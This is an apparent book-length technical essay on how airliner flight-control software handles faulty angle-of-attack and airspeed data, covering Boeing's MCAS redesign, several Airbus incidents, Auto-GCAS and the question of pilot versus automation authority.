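Each flight control computer now receives the readings from both vanes. Once the flaps are up, a *split-vane monitor* compares them. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer disables the Speed Trim System, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight. A SPEED TRIM FAIL light alerts the crew, who don't have to do anything.

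The 5.5-degree threshold has to allow for some disagreement between healthy vanes. They sit on opposite sides of the nose, so a turn or a gust can briefly give them different readings, and the sensors also have manufacturing tolerances. A lower threshold would shut MCAS down needlessly, while a higher one would let more bad readings through.

This is close to the scheme Bergstra and Burgess call a guarded reading. In their model, it misses slightly more real events than simply requiring both vanes to read high (about 0.002 against 0.0016), because any defect shuts the system down. Under the simpler rule, if a defective vane happens to read high, the healthy one can still trigger the system. A guarded reading does, however, alert the crew and the mechanics that something is broken.

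Readings that pass the monitor go through *middle-value selection*. The computer compares the two current readings with its own previous result, which starts at zero, and keeps the middle value. Suppose the vanes first read 6 and 8 degrees. The middle of 0, 6 and 8 is 6. If the aircraft then pitches up and the vanes read 11 and 13, the middle of 6, 11 and 13 is 11. When the angle rises and both readings are above the previous result, the computer keeps the lower one. With a threshold of 12 degrees, MCAS therefore does not activate until both vanes read above 12. As the angle falls again, the result follows the higher vane.

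The FAA says Boeing added this step to deal with a reading that oscillates slightly. If one vane stays at 8 degrees while the other swings between 6 and 10, the result settles at 8. But the step also makes the new MCAS more likely to miss an event. A vane that reads 5 degrees too low will pass the split-vane monitor, and MCAS will then start 5 degrees late.

Boeing also changed the conditions for activation. The angle of attack must now cross from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and the aircraft is in manual flight. A reading that was already above the threshold when the flaps came up no longer triggers activation.

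On both accident flights, the vanes differed by far more than 5.5 degrees. Even before the monitor's set time ran out, the middle-value step would have used the lower reading, from the working vane, and the left reading was already high before either crew retracted the flaps. So comparing the two vanes would very probably have kept MCAS from moving the tail on either flight.

### Limits on what a false reading can do

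The other changes apply even if a false reading gets through. The original MCAS could start again five seconds after each use of the trim switch. The new version allows one activation for each high-angle event, with a total movement of no more than 2.5 degrees. If the pilot trims against it, MCAS pauses. It may resume if the angle is still increasing, but only for the rest of the original movement. It cannot activate again until the angle of attack has dropped well below the threshold. When the angle drops, MCAS reverses its own nose-down movement and leaves the pilot's trimming in place.

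Boeing also capped the system's authority, meaning how far, how often and for how long it may move the stabilizer without the pilot's consent. The computer stores the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates. If repeated activations move the stabilizer too far from that position, MCAS and Speed Trim switch off for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the limit so that the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. The stored position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. Given the other changes, the FAA doesn't expect the system ever to reach the limit.

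These limits on movement work whatever causes the false reading, even when the same cause affects both vanes. Any voting rule protects the aircraft only against the combinations of bad readings its designers anticipated.

Comparing the flight control computers' outputs would not have replaced comparing the vanes. Boeing added a monitor to catch faults inside the two computers. Each computer now calculates the trim command independently and checks the other's output. If the commands differ for a total of one second, the monitor cuts off the faulty one. For a fair comparison, the standby computer uses the same sensor data as the active one, so two working computers given the same false angle will produce the same wrong command.

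### What it costs to switch MCAS off

A system that shuts down when its sensors disagree is safe only if the aircraft can do without it. Bergstra and Burgess's strongest objection to Boeing's plans was that if MCAS could switch itself off in flight, pilots would need simulator training for an aircraft that handled unlike the older 737. Needing that training anyway would weaken the case for having MCAS. A third vane would let a majority vote keep MCAS running after one failure, so it would shut down less often.

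The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Europe's counterpart to the FAA, tested the aircraft to find out how much losing MCAS mattered. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) concludes that the MAX needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stall behaviour and pitch control, but that the aircraft remains stable without it and can continue to a safe landing. Regulators require MCAS for certification, even though they let the aircraft fly without it, because certification covers every flight over the life of the fleet. The shutdown matters only if a vane fails and the aircraft also comes close to a stall on the same flight. Even then, the pilot keeps control of the aircraft but feels less resistance in the column.

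Bergstra and Burgess were right about the training, however. Both regulators required simulator sessions before pilots could fly the MAX again.

A board of specialists who had taken no part in the original certification also examined the new design. Their report, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), found the design compliant and safe, once Boeing and the FAA had completed a list of further checks.

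### One vane left

The new MCAS does not always compare two vanes. If a broken wire leaves the flight control computer with only one valid reading, MCAS uses that reading alone, without the split-vane monitor or the middle-value step.

After a broken circuit, MCAS relies on a single vane, as it did in the design that failed, but the break identifies which vane is faulty. When two valid readings disagree, the computer cannot tell which is wrong, so MCAS shuts down even though one vane is still healthy.

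The FAA says it accepts the arrangement because it keeps MCAS and Speed Trim available after a single detected failure, and because a second, independent failure on the same flight is "extremely improbable". If the second vane did fail and caused a false activation, MCAS would move the stabilizer only once, by up to 2.5 degrees.

The second reason, the limit on movement, is the stronger one. The double failure is improbable only if the two failures are independent, and a hailstorm or a flock of birds could break the wiring of one vane and bend the other. MCAS would then act on the bent vane's reading with nothing to compare it with. The limit on movement means the crew could cope whether or not the failures were independent.

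### XL Airways 888T: two frozen vanes against one working vane

Airbus chose to use three angle-of-attack sensors long before the MAX crashes. Grams luftfartsblogg's *max ogsa airbus har hatt sine problemer* (2019), a post on a Norwegian aviation blog, reports EASA's view that the A320's protection against high angles of attack is "robust", partly because a vote among three sensors can normally eliminate one false reading. In a 2008 accident, however, two of the three sensors gave false readings.

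On 27 November 2008 an A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France for checks at the end of its lease. It carried two pilots from XL Airways Germany, a third pilot from its owner, Air New Zealand, and four others. According to BEA's *Information Sheet I*, the first two angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving while the aircraft was cruising at about 32,000 feet and did not move again for the rest of the flight.

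Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. Water got inside two of them and froze at altitude. An A320's heating warms the sensor's external vane but not the inside of its body, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains in its account of the French investigation.

The investigators' final report, quoted in Albright's *case study airbus a320 232 d axla*, gives the frozen readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The readings were so close because both vanes had lined up with the same smooth airflow just before they froze. Bergstra and Burgess's model leaves this possibility out because its defective sensors give random readings. Two broken vanes pointing at random over a range of 30 degrees would come within 0.4 degrees of each other less than 3% of the time. On this aircraft, one cause stopped both vanes within about two minutes, in steady flight, so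 they were likely to agree.

The crew had no warning of the fault. Near the end of the flight, they decided to check the software that stops an A320 from stalling. Airbus's manual sets this check at 14,000 feet, but they did it at about 3,000. In the check, the pilot slows the aircraft and pulls back on the sidestick. As the measured angle of attack rises, the software should first stop the automatic trim from raising the nose, then apply full engine power. Finally, it should hold the aircraft just short of the stall, even with the stick fully back.

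The captain slowed the aircraft and waited. The true angle of attack was rising, but two of the three sensors still read about 4 degrees, so the protections never came on. The automatic trim kept moving the stabilizer until it reached its nose-up limit. At 99 knots, with the nose 18.6 degrees above the horizon, the stall warning sounded. The captain applied full power and pushed the nose down, as pilots learn to do. But the engines' thrust also pitched the nose up, and with the stabilizer at its limit he could not hold it down. Nobody followed the message to use the manual trim wheel. The nose rose to 57 degrees and the aircraft lost almost all its speed. It fell into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

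A vote among these sensors gives the wrong answer, because the middle of 3.8, 4.2 and any larger number is 4.2. According to the findings that Albright reproduces, the matching blockage of sensors 1 and 2 caused the loss of protection, and sensor 3 was working when the stall warning sounded. The findings do not explain how the computers treated sensor 3 in the minutes before the warning, but the protections behaved as they would have under a majority rule.

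The third sensor still triggered the stall warning. In effect, one high reading was enough to warn the pilots, but it took more than one for the software to take control. That is reasonable, since a false warning usually does less harm than a false movement of the controls. It failed here because the crew were flying slowly on purpose and expected the software to intervene first. By the time the warning came, the stabilizer was already at its limit.

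If both vanes on a MAX froze in the same way, they would also pass the 5.5-degree test, and MCAS would stay off during a real approach to a stall. On the MAX, at least for MCAS, failing to activate is a less serious error than activating wrongly.

Frozen vanes can also produce false alarms. *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2012), a thread on a pilots' forum, reproduces an Airbus bulletin about a flight on which all the angle-of-attack probes became blocked during the climb. As the aircraft's Mach number increased, the autopilot disconnected and the angle-of-attack protection activated. A wing stalls at a smaller angle at a higher Mach number, so the software lowers the protection's threshold as the aircraft accelerates, and a reading frozen at a harmless value can end up above it. Comparing the probes could not have identified a correct reading, because all of them were blocked.

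### A check that does not depend on the vanes

One check on the XL Airways flight did detect the fault. The A320 calculates its weight both from the angle of attack and by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. Once the vanes had frozen, the two results drifted apart, and a cockpit display showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight. The crew didn't notice it. The message was obscure and didn't mention the vanes, but the comparison behind it still worked with ice in the sensors because one of the two calculations didn't use them.

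The same idea can supply a third source of angle-of-attack data without a third vane. In steady flight with the wings level and little vertical wind,

angle of attack ≈ pitch − flight path angle,

where the flight path angle is how steeply the aircraft is climbing. An airliner with its nose 12 degrees up, climbing at 5 degrees, has an angle of attack of about 7. Gyroscopes and accelerometers inside the fuselage can supply both numbers. The estimate is rougher than a good vane's reading, since a gust can change the airflow before it changes the aircraft's path, but it would have been quite good enough to reject 74.5 degrees on the Ethiopian flight. It would also have broken the tie between the two vanes. Nuclear warning systems rely on a similar principle, dual phenomenology, which requires two types of sensor working on different physical principles to confirm an attack.

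EASA wanted better angle-of-attack data for more than MCAS. It found that successive versions of the 737 had used angle of attack in more and more systems, while separate computers still processed the signal from each vane. Comparing the vanes inside MCAS did not protect those other systems. If the captain's vane broke just after take-off, the stick shaker would still rattle the control column and the captain would still see false speed and altitude readings, even with MCAS safely shut down. In simulator tests, EASA judged the crew's workload in this situation excessive. It had the procedure for unreliable airspeed rewritten, and under the new one pilots can silence the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker.

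For the longer term, EASA and Boeing agreed on an "AOA Integrity Enhancement", which Boeing would build into the 737-10 (the MAX 10) from the start of production and then fit to MAX aircraft already in service. It was meant to make angle-of-attack data more reliable and reduce the crew's workload after a single vane failed. EASA let the MAX return to service without it because it considered the aircraft already safe with the changes it had ordered.

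The FAA certified the MAX 10, which has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, on 20 October 2026. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) reports that the FAA required the improvement for approval. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports that Boeing tested the system during the certification flights and plans to introduce it across the MAX family.

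The announcements explain the system's purpose more clearly than how it works. CAPA calls it an enhanced sensor, Boeing calls it an enhanced system, and AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* describes it as a way to address erroneous angle-of-attack information. The difference matters for common-cause failures, because an improved vane would fail less often but could still freeze at the same time as its neighbour, while a value calculated from other instruments would not freeze with them.

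AVweb also reports that from October 2027, any newly certificated 737 must have the enhanced angle-of-attack protection and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029 to modify the MAX aircraft they already fly, almost nine years after EASA announced its agreement with Boeing. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026.

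## Should automation be able to overrule the pilot?

Some false readings will get through no matter how carefully engineers compare sensors. The outcome then depends partly on whether the pilot or the software has final authority. Airbus and Boeing answered that question differently long before the MAX crashes.

Airbus and Boeing both build *fly-by-wire* airliners, in which the pilot's controls send electronic signals to computers that move the elevators and other surfaces. Every command passes through software, which can block it. *Envelope protection* is flight software that keeps an aircraft within limits of angle, speed and load. Airbus uses *hard limits*, which a pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing uses *soft limits*, which a pilot can exceed by using more force.

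### How the limits work

An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, and computers turn its movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The set of rules they follow is called a *flight control law*. In normal law, which applies unless something fails, pulling back on the stick requests a *load factor*, which is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight and equals 1 g in steady level flight. With the flaps and slats retracted, the computers keep the load factor between −1 g and 2.5 g. They also keep the nose between 15 degrees below the horizon and 30 degrees above it, and they limit bank and speed.

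Above a certain angle of attack, the stick controls the angle of attack instead of the load factor. Pulling the stick fully back then gives the highest angle the software allows, just short of a stall. If the angle gets too close to that maximum, the automatic throttle applies full power, regardless of where the pilot has set the levers.

When the computers detect certain failures, they switch to a law with fewer limits.

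| Law | When it applies | Limits on the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No relevant failure detected | Hard limits on load, pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate | After failures such as the loss of two air data sources | The load limit stays; some or all of the others go, depending on the failure |
| Direct | After further failures, such as the loss of all three inertial reference units | No protections: the stick moves the surfaces directly, and the pilots trim by hand |

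On Boeing's 777, motors push back against the control column when the pilot passes a limit. The extra force warns that the aircraft is leaving its normal range, but a pilot who keeps pulling can still exceed the limit. These protections also turn off after enough failures. The 737 MAX has an older design, in which cables and hydraulics connect the column to the elevators, so it never had the 777's full set of soft limits.

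### The case for each

A hard limit lets a pilot act without hesitating. Suppose an airliner is descending at 10 degrees and 300 knots towards a hillside. If the pilot pulls out at load factor *n*, the height it loses before levelling off is roughly

*h* = *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*),

where *v* is the speed, *γ* the angle of descent and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 2.5 g, the aircraft loses about 25 metres. A pilot who pushed through a soft limit and pulled 3 g would lose about 18. But at that speed and angle, every second of hesitation costs 27 metres. An Airbus pilot can pull the stick straight back to the stop without worrying about stalling or breaking the wings, and the second saved is worth about four times as much as the extra half g.

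The extra force matters more in a steeper dive. At 30 degrees it saves about 54 metres of height, while hesitating for a second loses 77. Boeing's defenders can also point out that regulators require an airliner's structure to survive one and a half times its limit load without breaking, which is 3.75 g for an aircraft with a 2.5 g limit. Pulling 3 g might bend the aircraft, but that is better than hitting a hill.

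Soft limits also let pilots respond to emergencies that the engineers did not foresee, including false sensor data. Automation applies a limit on angle of attack to the measured angle, which may be wrong. A pilot who can see that the measurement is wrong can override a soft limit, but a frightened or confused pilot can also override a limit that was right.

On Air France 447, ice made the airspeed readings disagree, the flight computers left normal law, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. The hard limits in normal law would have prevented the stall. The Airbus design returns control to the pilots when it detects bad data, which is also when they are likely to be confused. If it doesn't detect the bad data, normal law continues and applies the hard limits to a false measurement.

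Accident rates are unlikely to settle the argument. Modern airliners from both companies crash very seldom, and they differ in much besides their limits.

### Why MCAS fits neither philosophy

In theory, MCAS followed Boeing's principle that the pilot decides, because the crew could trim against it or disconnect the motor that moved the stabilizer.

In practice, MCAS worked differently from the soft limits on the 777. The 777's control column resists the pilot's pull only while the pilot is pulling. MCAS moved the stabilizer, and pulling on the column, however hard, did not move it back. MCAS also activated again after each correction, Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals, and the cutout switches that stopped it also disabled electric trim.

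*Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023) claims that the original MCAS had absolute authority and no switch to cut it off. This is an overstatement, since two of the three crews who met a false activation on the Lion Air and Ethiopian aircraft stopped it with the cutout switches. But a pilot's right to overrule an automated system is of little use if the pilot doesn't know the system exists, or has to give up something essential to stop it.

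### Qantas 72: false data that passed the filter

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising over the Indian Ocean on its way from Singapore to Perth. It had three *air data inertial reference units* (ADIRUs), which turn raw sensor signals into values such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. One of them began to send short bursts of false values, or spikes, labelled as valid, even though the vanes that measure angle of attack were working.

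Airbus had expected occasional spikes and had built a filter into the flight control computers. It worked roughly like this:

1. The computers compared the three angle-of-attack values with their median. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they stopped using that source for the rest of the flight.
2. To control the aircraft, they normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2.
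3. If either of those two values jumped away from the median, the computers ignored the current data and held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they went back to the current data.

The filter removes a single short spike completely, and step 1 removes a long one. The filter fails if a short spike starts the 1.2-second hold and another is present just as the hold ends. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the second spike reads 50. The computers would then average the two and use 26 degrees as the aircraft's angle of attack, which is well into a stall.

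This happened on Qantas 72, when the computers ordered the nose down and the aircraft dropped about 650 feet. Less than three minutes later, another badly timed pair of spikes caused a smaller dive of about 400 feet. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The two dives injured 119 people, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The false command lasted less than two seconds each time. During the first dive, the captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft initially did not respond. The software treated this as a pilot pulling back at a dangerously high angle of attack, the mistake that the protection exists to prevent. A hard limit cannot distinguish a pilot who is making an error from one who is correcting the computer's error.

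SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, quotes the conclusions of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. The bureau blamed a failure in one ADIRU combined with a design limitation in the flight control software, which mattered only in "a very rare and specific situation". It knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Airbus was still right to redesign the algorithm, because the more spikes a faulty unit produces, the more likely the unlucky timing becomes.

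### Lufthansa 1829: switching off the data to regain control

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board received a command that, unlike those on Qantas 72, did not end by itself.

The aircraft was climbing out of Bilbao, bound for Munich, when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at similar angles. As on the XL Airways flight, two matching false values could outvote the working vane. This time they caused a false alarm, because the protection's threshold fell below the frozen reading as the Mach number rose. The computers then lowered the nose to reduce the angle of attack, but the reading they relied on stayed the same.

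MCAS had failed in the same way because of a biased vane. The aircraft descended at up to about 4,000 feet a minute and lost roughly 4,000 feet. The crew stopped the descent by pulling the stick about halfway back, but they had to hold it there.

To end the false command altogether, the crew had to get the aircraft out of normal law. After consulting technicians on the ground, they switched off air data equipment, which made the computers revert to alternate law. The protection stopped pushing the nose down, and the crew landed safely in Munich.

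EASA afterwards ordered airlines to add a procedure to the A320 family's flight manual. If the nose keeps going down and pulling back on the stick doesn't stop it, the crew must immediately switch off two of the three air data units. The procedure works, but it is a strange way for pilots to overrule the software, because they have to make it register additional equipment failures.

It also requires them to understand why the nose is dropping. The Lufthansa crew were at about 31,000 feet and had time to ask for help. If the protection had activated soon after take-off, they would have had far less time to diagnose the fault.

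### JetBlue 1230: an error inside the computer

Limiting the pilot's commands does not stop the computer from generating a wrong command itself. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air with the autopilot on. Its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of American accident records, reproduces the NTSB's account.

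The A320 has two *elevator and aileron computers* (ELACs), which calculate how those control surfaces should move. JetBlue traced the fault to the second one, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigator BEA, reports that the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred as control switched between the computers.

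Airbus suspects a *single event upset*, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but this one. Because this evidence relies on elimination, the cause could still be something Airbus did not think to test.

Airbus publicly blamed intense solar radiation. SIDC doubts this because no burst of energetic solar particles was in progress that day. It considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. The cause matters because airlines could respond to solar storms by watching forecasts and changing routes, but cosmic rays reach cruising altitude all the time.

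On 28 November Airbus told airlines to remove the affected software, L104, and return to the previous version, L103+. European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day. EASA's directive required the change before the next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. NDTV reported that as many as 6,000 aircraft, about half the world's A320 fleet, needed the change. The work took around three hours per aircraft, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed it.

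Airbus developed L104 as an enhancement to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, according to an Airbus document cited by the French aviation site AeroMorning. Yet Airbus warned that the vulnerability could, at worst, move the elevator violently enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. A faulty computer might overload the wings, which normal law prevents the pilot from doing.

Engineers have familiar remedies for bit flips. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the main protection as a vote among several channels doing the same calculation. Software can add a second layer of protection. Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear system, whose programmers kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could detect the damage and restore the value from another.

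Daniels suggests, while making clear that he is guessing, that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked this kind of protection in the software. That would explain why a software update could make the aircraft vulnerable to a hardware event.

The investigation has not confirmed Airbus's explanation. The NTSB's preliminary report, released on 29 January 2026, says only that Airbus identified a concern with the software's design as a "possible contributing factor". NTSB investigators have examined the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, and sent other components to their makers. In May 2026, Daniels wrote that the inquiry was still open and that Airbus had released nothing further. In a directive proposed in 2026, EASA still calls the computer's malfunction a possible contributing factor.

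The flight crew's authority made little difference during the incident, and the rest of the automatic system protected the aircraft. A pilot might need about four or five seconds to recognise the problem and respond, and by then the autopilot had already corrected the path.

### When the machine should win: Auto-GCAS

These failures might suggest that pilots should always be able to stop the software. A system on American fighters is good evidence against another lesson they might suggest, that the software should seldom act first.

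Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too long on something else. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) uses the aircraft's position and path and a digital terrain map to calculate repeatedly whether rolling to wings-level and pulling up hard would still clear the ground. When the margin is almost gone, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it flies the recovery automatically and then hands back control.

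The developers of Auto-GCAS, who included the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA, ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm, second not impede the pilot, and third prevent collisions. Because of this order, it waits until the last moment to act. Fighters fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and an alert pilot who means to recover will normally have done so by then. Waiting avoids most false alarms, and the pilot can still cancel a recovery with a switch on the stick.

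The US Air Force credits Auto-GCAS with saving at least ten aircrew since it entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It is fairly clear what would have happened otherwise, since the jets were seconds from the ground and their pilots were not responding. This makes the count more credible than many such counts, but it leaves out unnecessary recoveries, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. Lockheed Martin began fitting Auto-GCAS to the F-35 in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule.

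False data can mislead Auto-GCAS too. If the map or the aircraft's calculated position is wrong, the system may pull up over flat ground or fail to pull up before a mountain. But an unnecessary pull-up takes the aircraft away from the ground, which is usually safe, and a missed one leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system. MCAS's false activations instead pushed airliners towards the ground, usually soon after take-off.

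An airliner would need a gentler version of the design, because the fighter's recovery can reach about 5 g, twice an airliner's normal limit, and passengers may be out of their seats. The gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when the crew might still be about to act, so it would produce more unwanted interventions.

### SA-MCAS: letting the evidence decide

Curran, Kennings and Shin argue against always giving priority to either the pilot or the software. In their view, the original MCAS favoured the software and Boeing's redesign favours the pilot, so each can fail when the side it favours is wrong. They propose Semi-Autonomous MCAS (SA-MCAS), which would choose between the two based on the evidence at the time.

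The evidence comes from a *synthetic air data system*, software that estimates a measurement without using the sensor that normally provides it. SA-MCAS works in stages:

1. It estimates the angle of attack in two ways. One uses the components of the aircraft's velocity through the air, and the other a model of how much lift the wing produces at a given angle, Mach number and altitude.
2. If the two estimates differ by more than a small tolerance, it discards them.
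3. If they agree, it compares the result with the left vane and then, if necessary, with the right one. It accepts a vane's reading only if that reading is close to the estimate.
4. If an accepted reading indicates a stall, SA-MCAS moves the stabilizer. If no reading passes, it does nothing.

The system can activate repeatedly during one event, unlike Boeing's new MCAS. The estimate is only a check, so a false estimate can't trigger the system unless a vane agrees with it.

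To test the idea, the three researchers built a simulator from public information about the 737 MAX and wrote scripts to act as the pilot. They simulated false readings from one vane, including sudden jumps, constant errors and gradual drifts. In other tests, the simulated pilot deliberately stalled the aircraft. The table gives the point at which recovery began to fail.

| Test | Original MCAS | Boeing's new MCAS | SA-MCAS |
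|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error on one vane | 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
| Duration of an 18° error, with the pilot reacting after 5 seconds | 40.5 seconds | No failure | No failure |
| Pilot's reaction time with an 18° error | 2.8 seconds | No failure | No failure |
| Nose-up angle in a deliberate stall | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Pilot's reaction time in a deliberate stall | 5.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

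In these tests, SA-MCAS rejects the false readings, as Boeing's new MCAS does, and helps as much in a real stall as Boeing's original MCAS did. The new MCAS gives the pilot 1.7 seconds less to respond in the deliberate stall because it can move the stabilizer only once.

The stall results are less damaging to Boeing's redesign than they look. A nose-up angle of 46 degrees is far outside normal airline flying. The new version of MCAS also did badly in the simulation at stall recovery, which regulators do not rely on it to do, since it exists to correct the feel of the column. The loss of 1.7 seconds would be a serious objection if the aircraft needed an automatic stall recovery system.

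The simulated pilot also may not represent a real one well. In the false-reading tests, the scripted pilot trims by turning the manual wheel at a constant 3.5 rotations a second. At the paper's figure of 18 rotations per degree, undoing a full MCAS movement takes almost 13 seconds. The Lion Air captain used electric trim and kept his aircraft under control through more than twenty activations. The 2.8-second limit for reacting to a false reading is therefore a better estimate for this script than for airline pilots.

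Curran and colleagues claim that SA-MCAS can also prevent a false activation when both vanes are wrong, which would be its main advantage over Boeing's design. The claim is reasonable in principle, but their published stress tests put false data into only one vane at a time, so the results do not demonstrate it. They also say that the synthetic estimates ensure the problem "will never arise", which is too strong because both estimates use data from the same air data units as the vanes. On the Ethiopian flight, the false angle of attack had also corrupted the captain's airspeed, so an estimate that used that airspeed could have been wrong too.

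SA-MCAS perhaps does less to arbitrate between the pilot and the automation than its inventors suggest. It checks the data behind the automation, and if the data pass, the automation acts. None of its steps examines what the pilot is doing or tries to judge whether the pilot is right. This makes it a trigger with a better test of its input, which may be more useful than an arbiter because several instruments can estimate angle of attack, while a pilot's intentions are hard to measure.

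The paper also recommends letting pilots switch SA-MCAS off. It concedes that this may seem to contradict its original aim, since it returns final authority to the human. It defends the option as a way to regain trust, and argues that a pilot disabling the system falls outside the conflict the paper set out to solve. A better defence is that the check itself could be wrong.

### How much authority should a false reading have?

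Soft limits would not have prevented all of these problems. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777, a fly-by-wire aircraft with soft limits, was climbing out of Perth when its air data unit began supplying false acceleration data because its software had started using a sensor that had failed years earlier. The autopilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet while losing speed, until the stall warning sounded. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. Boeing's design philosophy made it easy for him to take over, but the automation had already brought the aircraft close to a stall.

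So the pilot's final authority has to come with enough time to use it. If a false command moves a control at a steady rate, then

movement before the pilot stops it = rate × (time to recognise the fault + time to disconnect the system).

A designer can shorten both times with clear warnings and a simple switch, but neither will reach zero, and both may sometimes be long. The designer can also cap the total movement, which works even if the pilot takes much longer than expected. Boeing's cap in the new MCAS has done more to restore the pilot's authority than the cutout switches, which the aircraft already had.

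Limiting the automation's authority can do harm when the sensor reading is correct. If Auto-GCAS could pull up only gently, it would fail to save some of the pilots it was built to protect, and if an Airbus's stall protection could make only small corrections, more pilots would stall. Full authority is easiest to justify where a missed event is nearly always fatal, the person has no time left to act, and a false activation does little harm. Auto-GCAS meets these conditions well, but the original MCAS met none of them.

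Stall protection on an Airbus is a harder case, because a false activation and a missed stall can both kill. The Qantas and Lufthansa incidents are a good reason to make hard limits depend on better evidence, but not to abolish them, because the incidents don't show how many stalls those limits have prevented. An aircraft could keep a hard limit on angle of attack while its inertial instruments roughly agree with the vanes, and change to a soft limit when they do not. The pilots would need a clear message that the limit had changed, and practice at flying without it. Otherwise the change would put more crews in the position of the Air France 447 pilots, who stalled their aircraft after it lost its stall protection.

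## What goes wrong when software blocks an action or a warning?

Designers let software veto inputs because sensors and people make mistakes. The software can reject a reading that looks impossible or a command that would be disastrous at the wrong moment. But it can also reject a good input or let a bad one through.

Blocking a good input sometimes costs little. The redesigned MCAS shuts down when its two vanes disagree, and the aircraft can land safely without it. The cost is much higher when the software takes away something the crew needs. Vetoes take four main forms:

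- **Discarding a reading:** the software drops one value and carries on with the rest. If that value was true, the software goes on working with false data, often without telling anyone. On the XL Airways A320, two frozen vanes seem to have outvoted the working one in this way.
- **Disconnecting:** the automation stops and hands control to the crew. If its data were sound, or the fault was brief, the crew must take over an aircraft that the automation could have kept flying.
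- **Silencing a warning:** the software suppresses an alarm because it judges the data behind it unreliable. If the danger is real, the crew hears what it would hear if there were no danger.
- **Refusing a human command:** the pilot asks for something and the software withholds it. If the pilot was right, the correct action has no effect, and the pilot may not know why.

When software blocks one thing, that can also lead it to block another. On Air France Flight 447, the computers discarded airspeed readings, disconnected the autopilot and later silenced the stall warning.

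### How ice changed the airspeed on Air France 447

An airliner measures its speed with *pitot probes*, small forward-facing tubes in which the oncoming air builds up pressure. Computers compare this total pressure, *P*ₜ, with the static pressure of the surrounding air, *P*ₛ. Below the speed of sound,

*P*ₜ / *P*ₛ = (1 + 0.2*M*²)^3.5,

where *M* is the Mach number. At Mach 0.8 the total pressure is about 52% higher than the static pressure. If ice crystals block the tube and the measured difference drops to about 6%, the computers calculate Mach 0.3.

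BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes what happens when ice blocks the airspeed probes of an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet. The indicated airspeed would fall from 272 knots to 97, and the displayed altitude would drop by about 300 feet, although neither had really changed. The computers would also calculate a 249-knot tailwind when the real wind was a 30-knot headwind, which strongly suggests that the airspeed is wrong. The probes have heaters, and such a blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

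The A330's flight control computers checked for bad airspeed readings in several ways. They normally used the median of three readings. If one differed too much from the other two, they dropped it and averaged the remaining pair. If those two also disagreed, the computers rejected both and switched to alternate law, which has no stall protection. They made the same switch if the speed they were using fell by more than 30 knots in one second. The autopilot ran on separate computers, which needed at least two valid sources of air data and two valid inertial units.

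These tests correctly identified a fault. At 02:10:05 Universal Time on 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, the aircraft's airspeed readings no longer agreed, probably because ice had blocked its probes. The vetoes did harm because they removed more than the bad data.

### A degraded aircraft and no diagnosis

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Within seconds they lost the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the bars on their displays that guide pitch and roll. Alerts such as "autopilot off" identify the function that was lost, so a crew has to work out from them that the probes are blocked.

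The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot flying corrected the roll with large sidestick movements and also pulled back, raising the nose from about 2.5 degrees in level cruise to 11 degrees in ten seconds. If he had kept the nose angle and engine power about the same, the aircraft would probably have stayed close to its normal speed.

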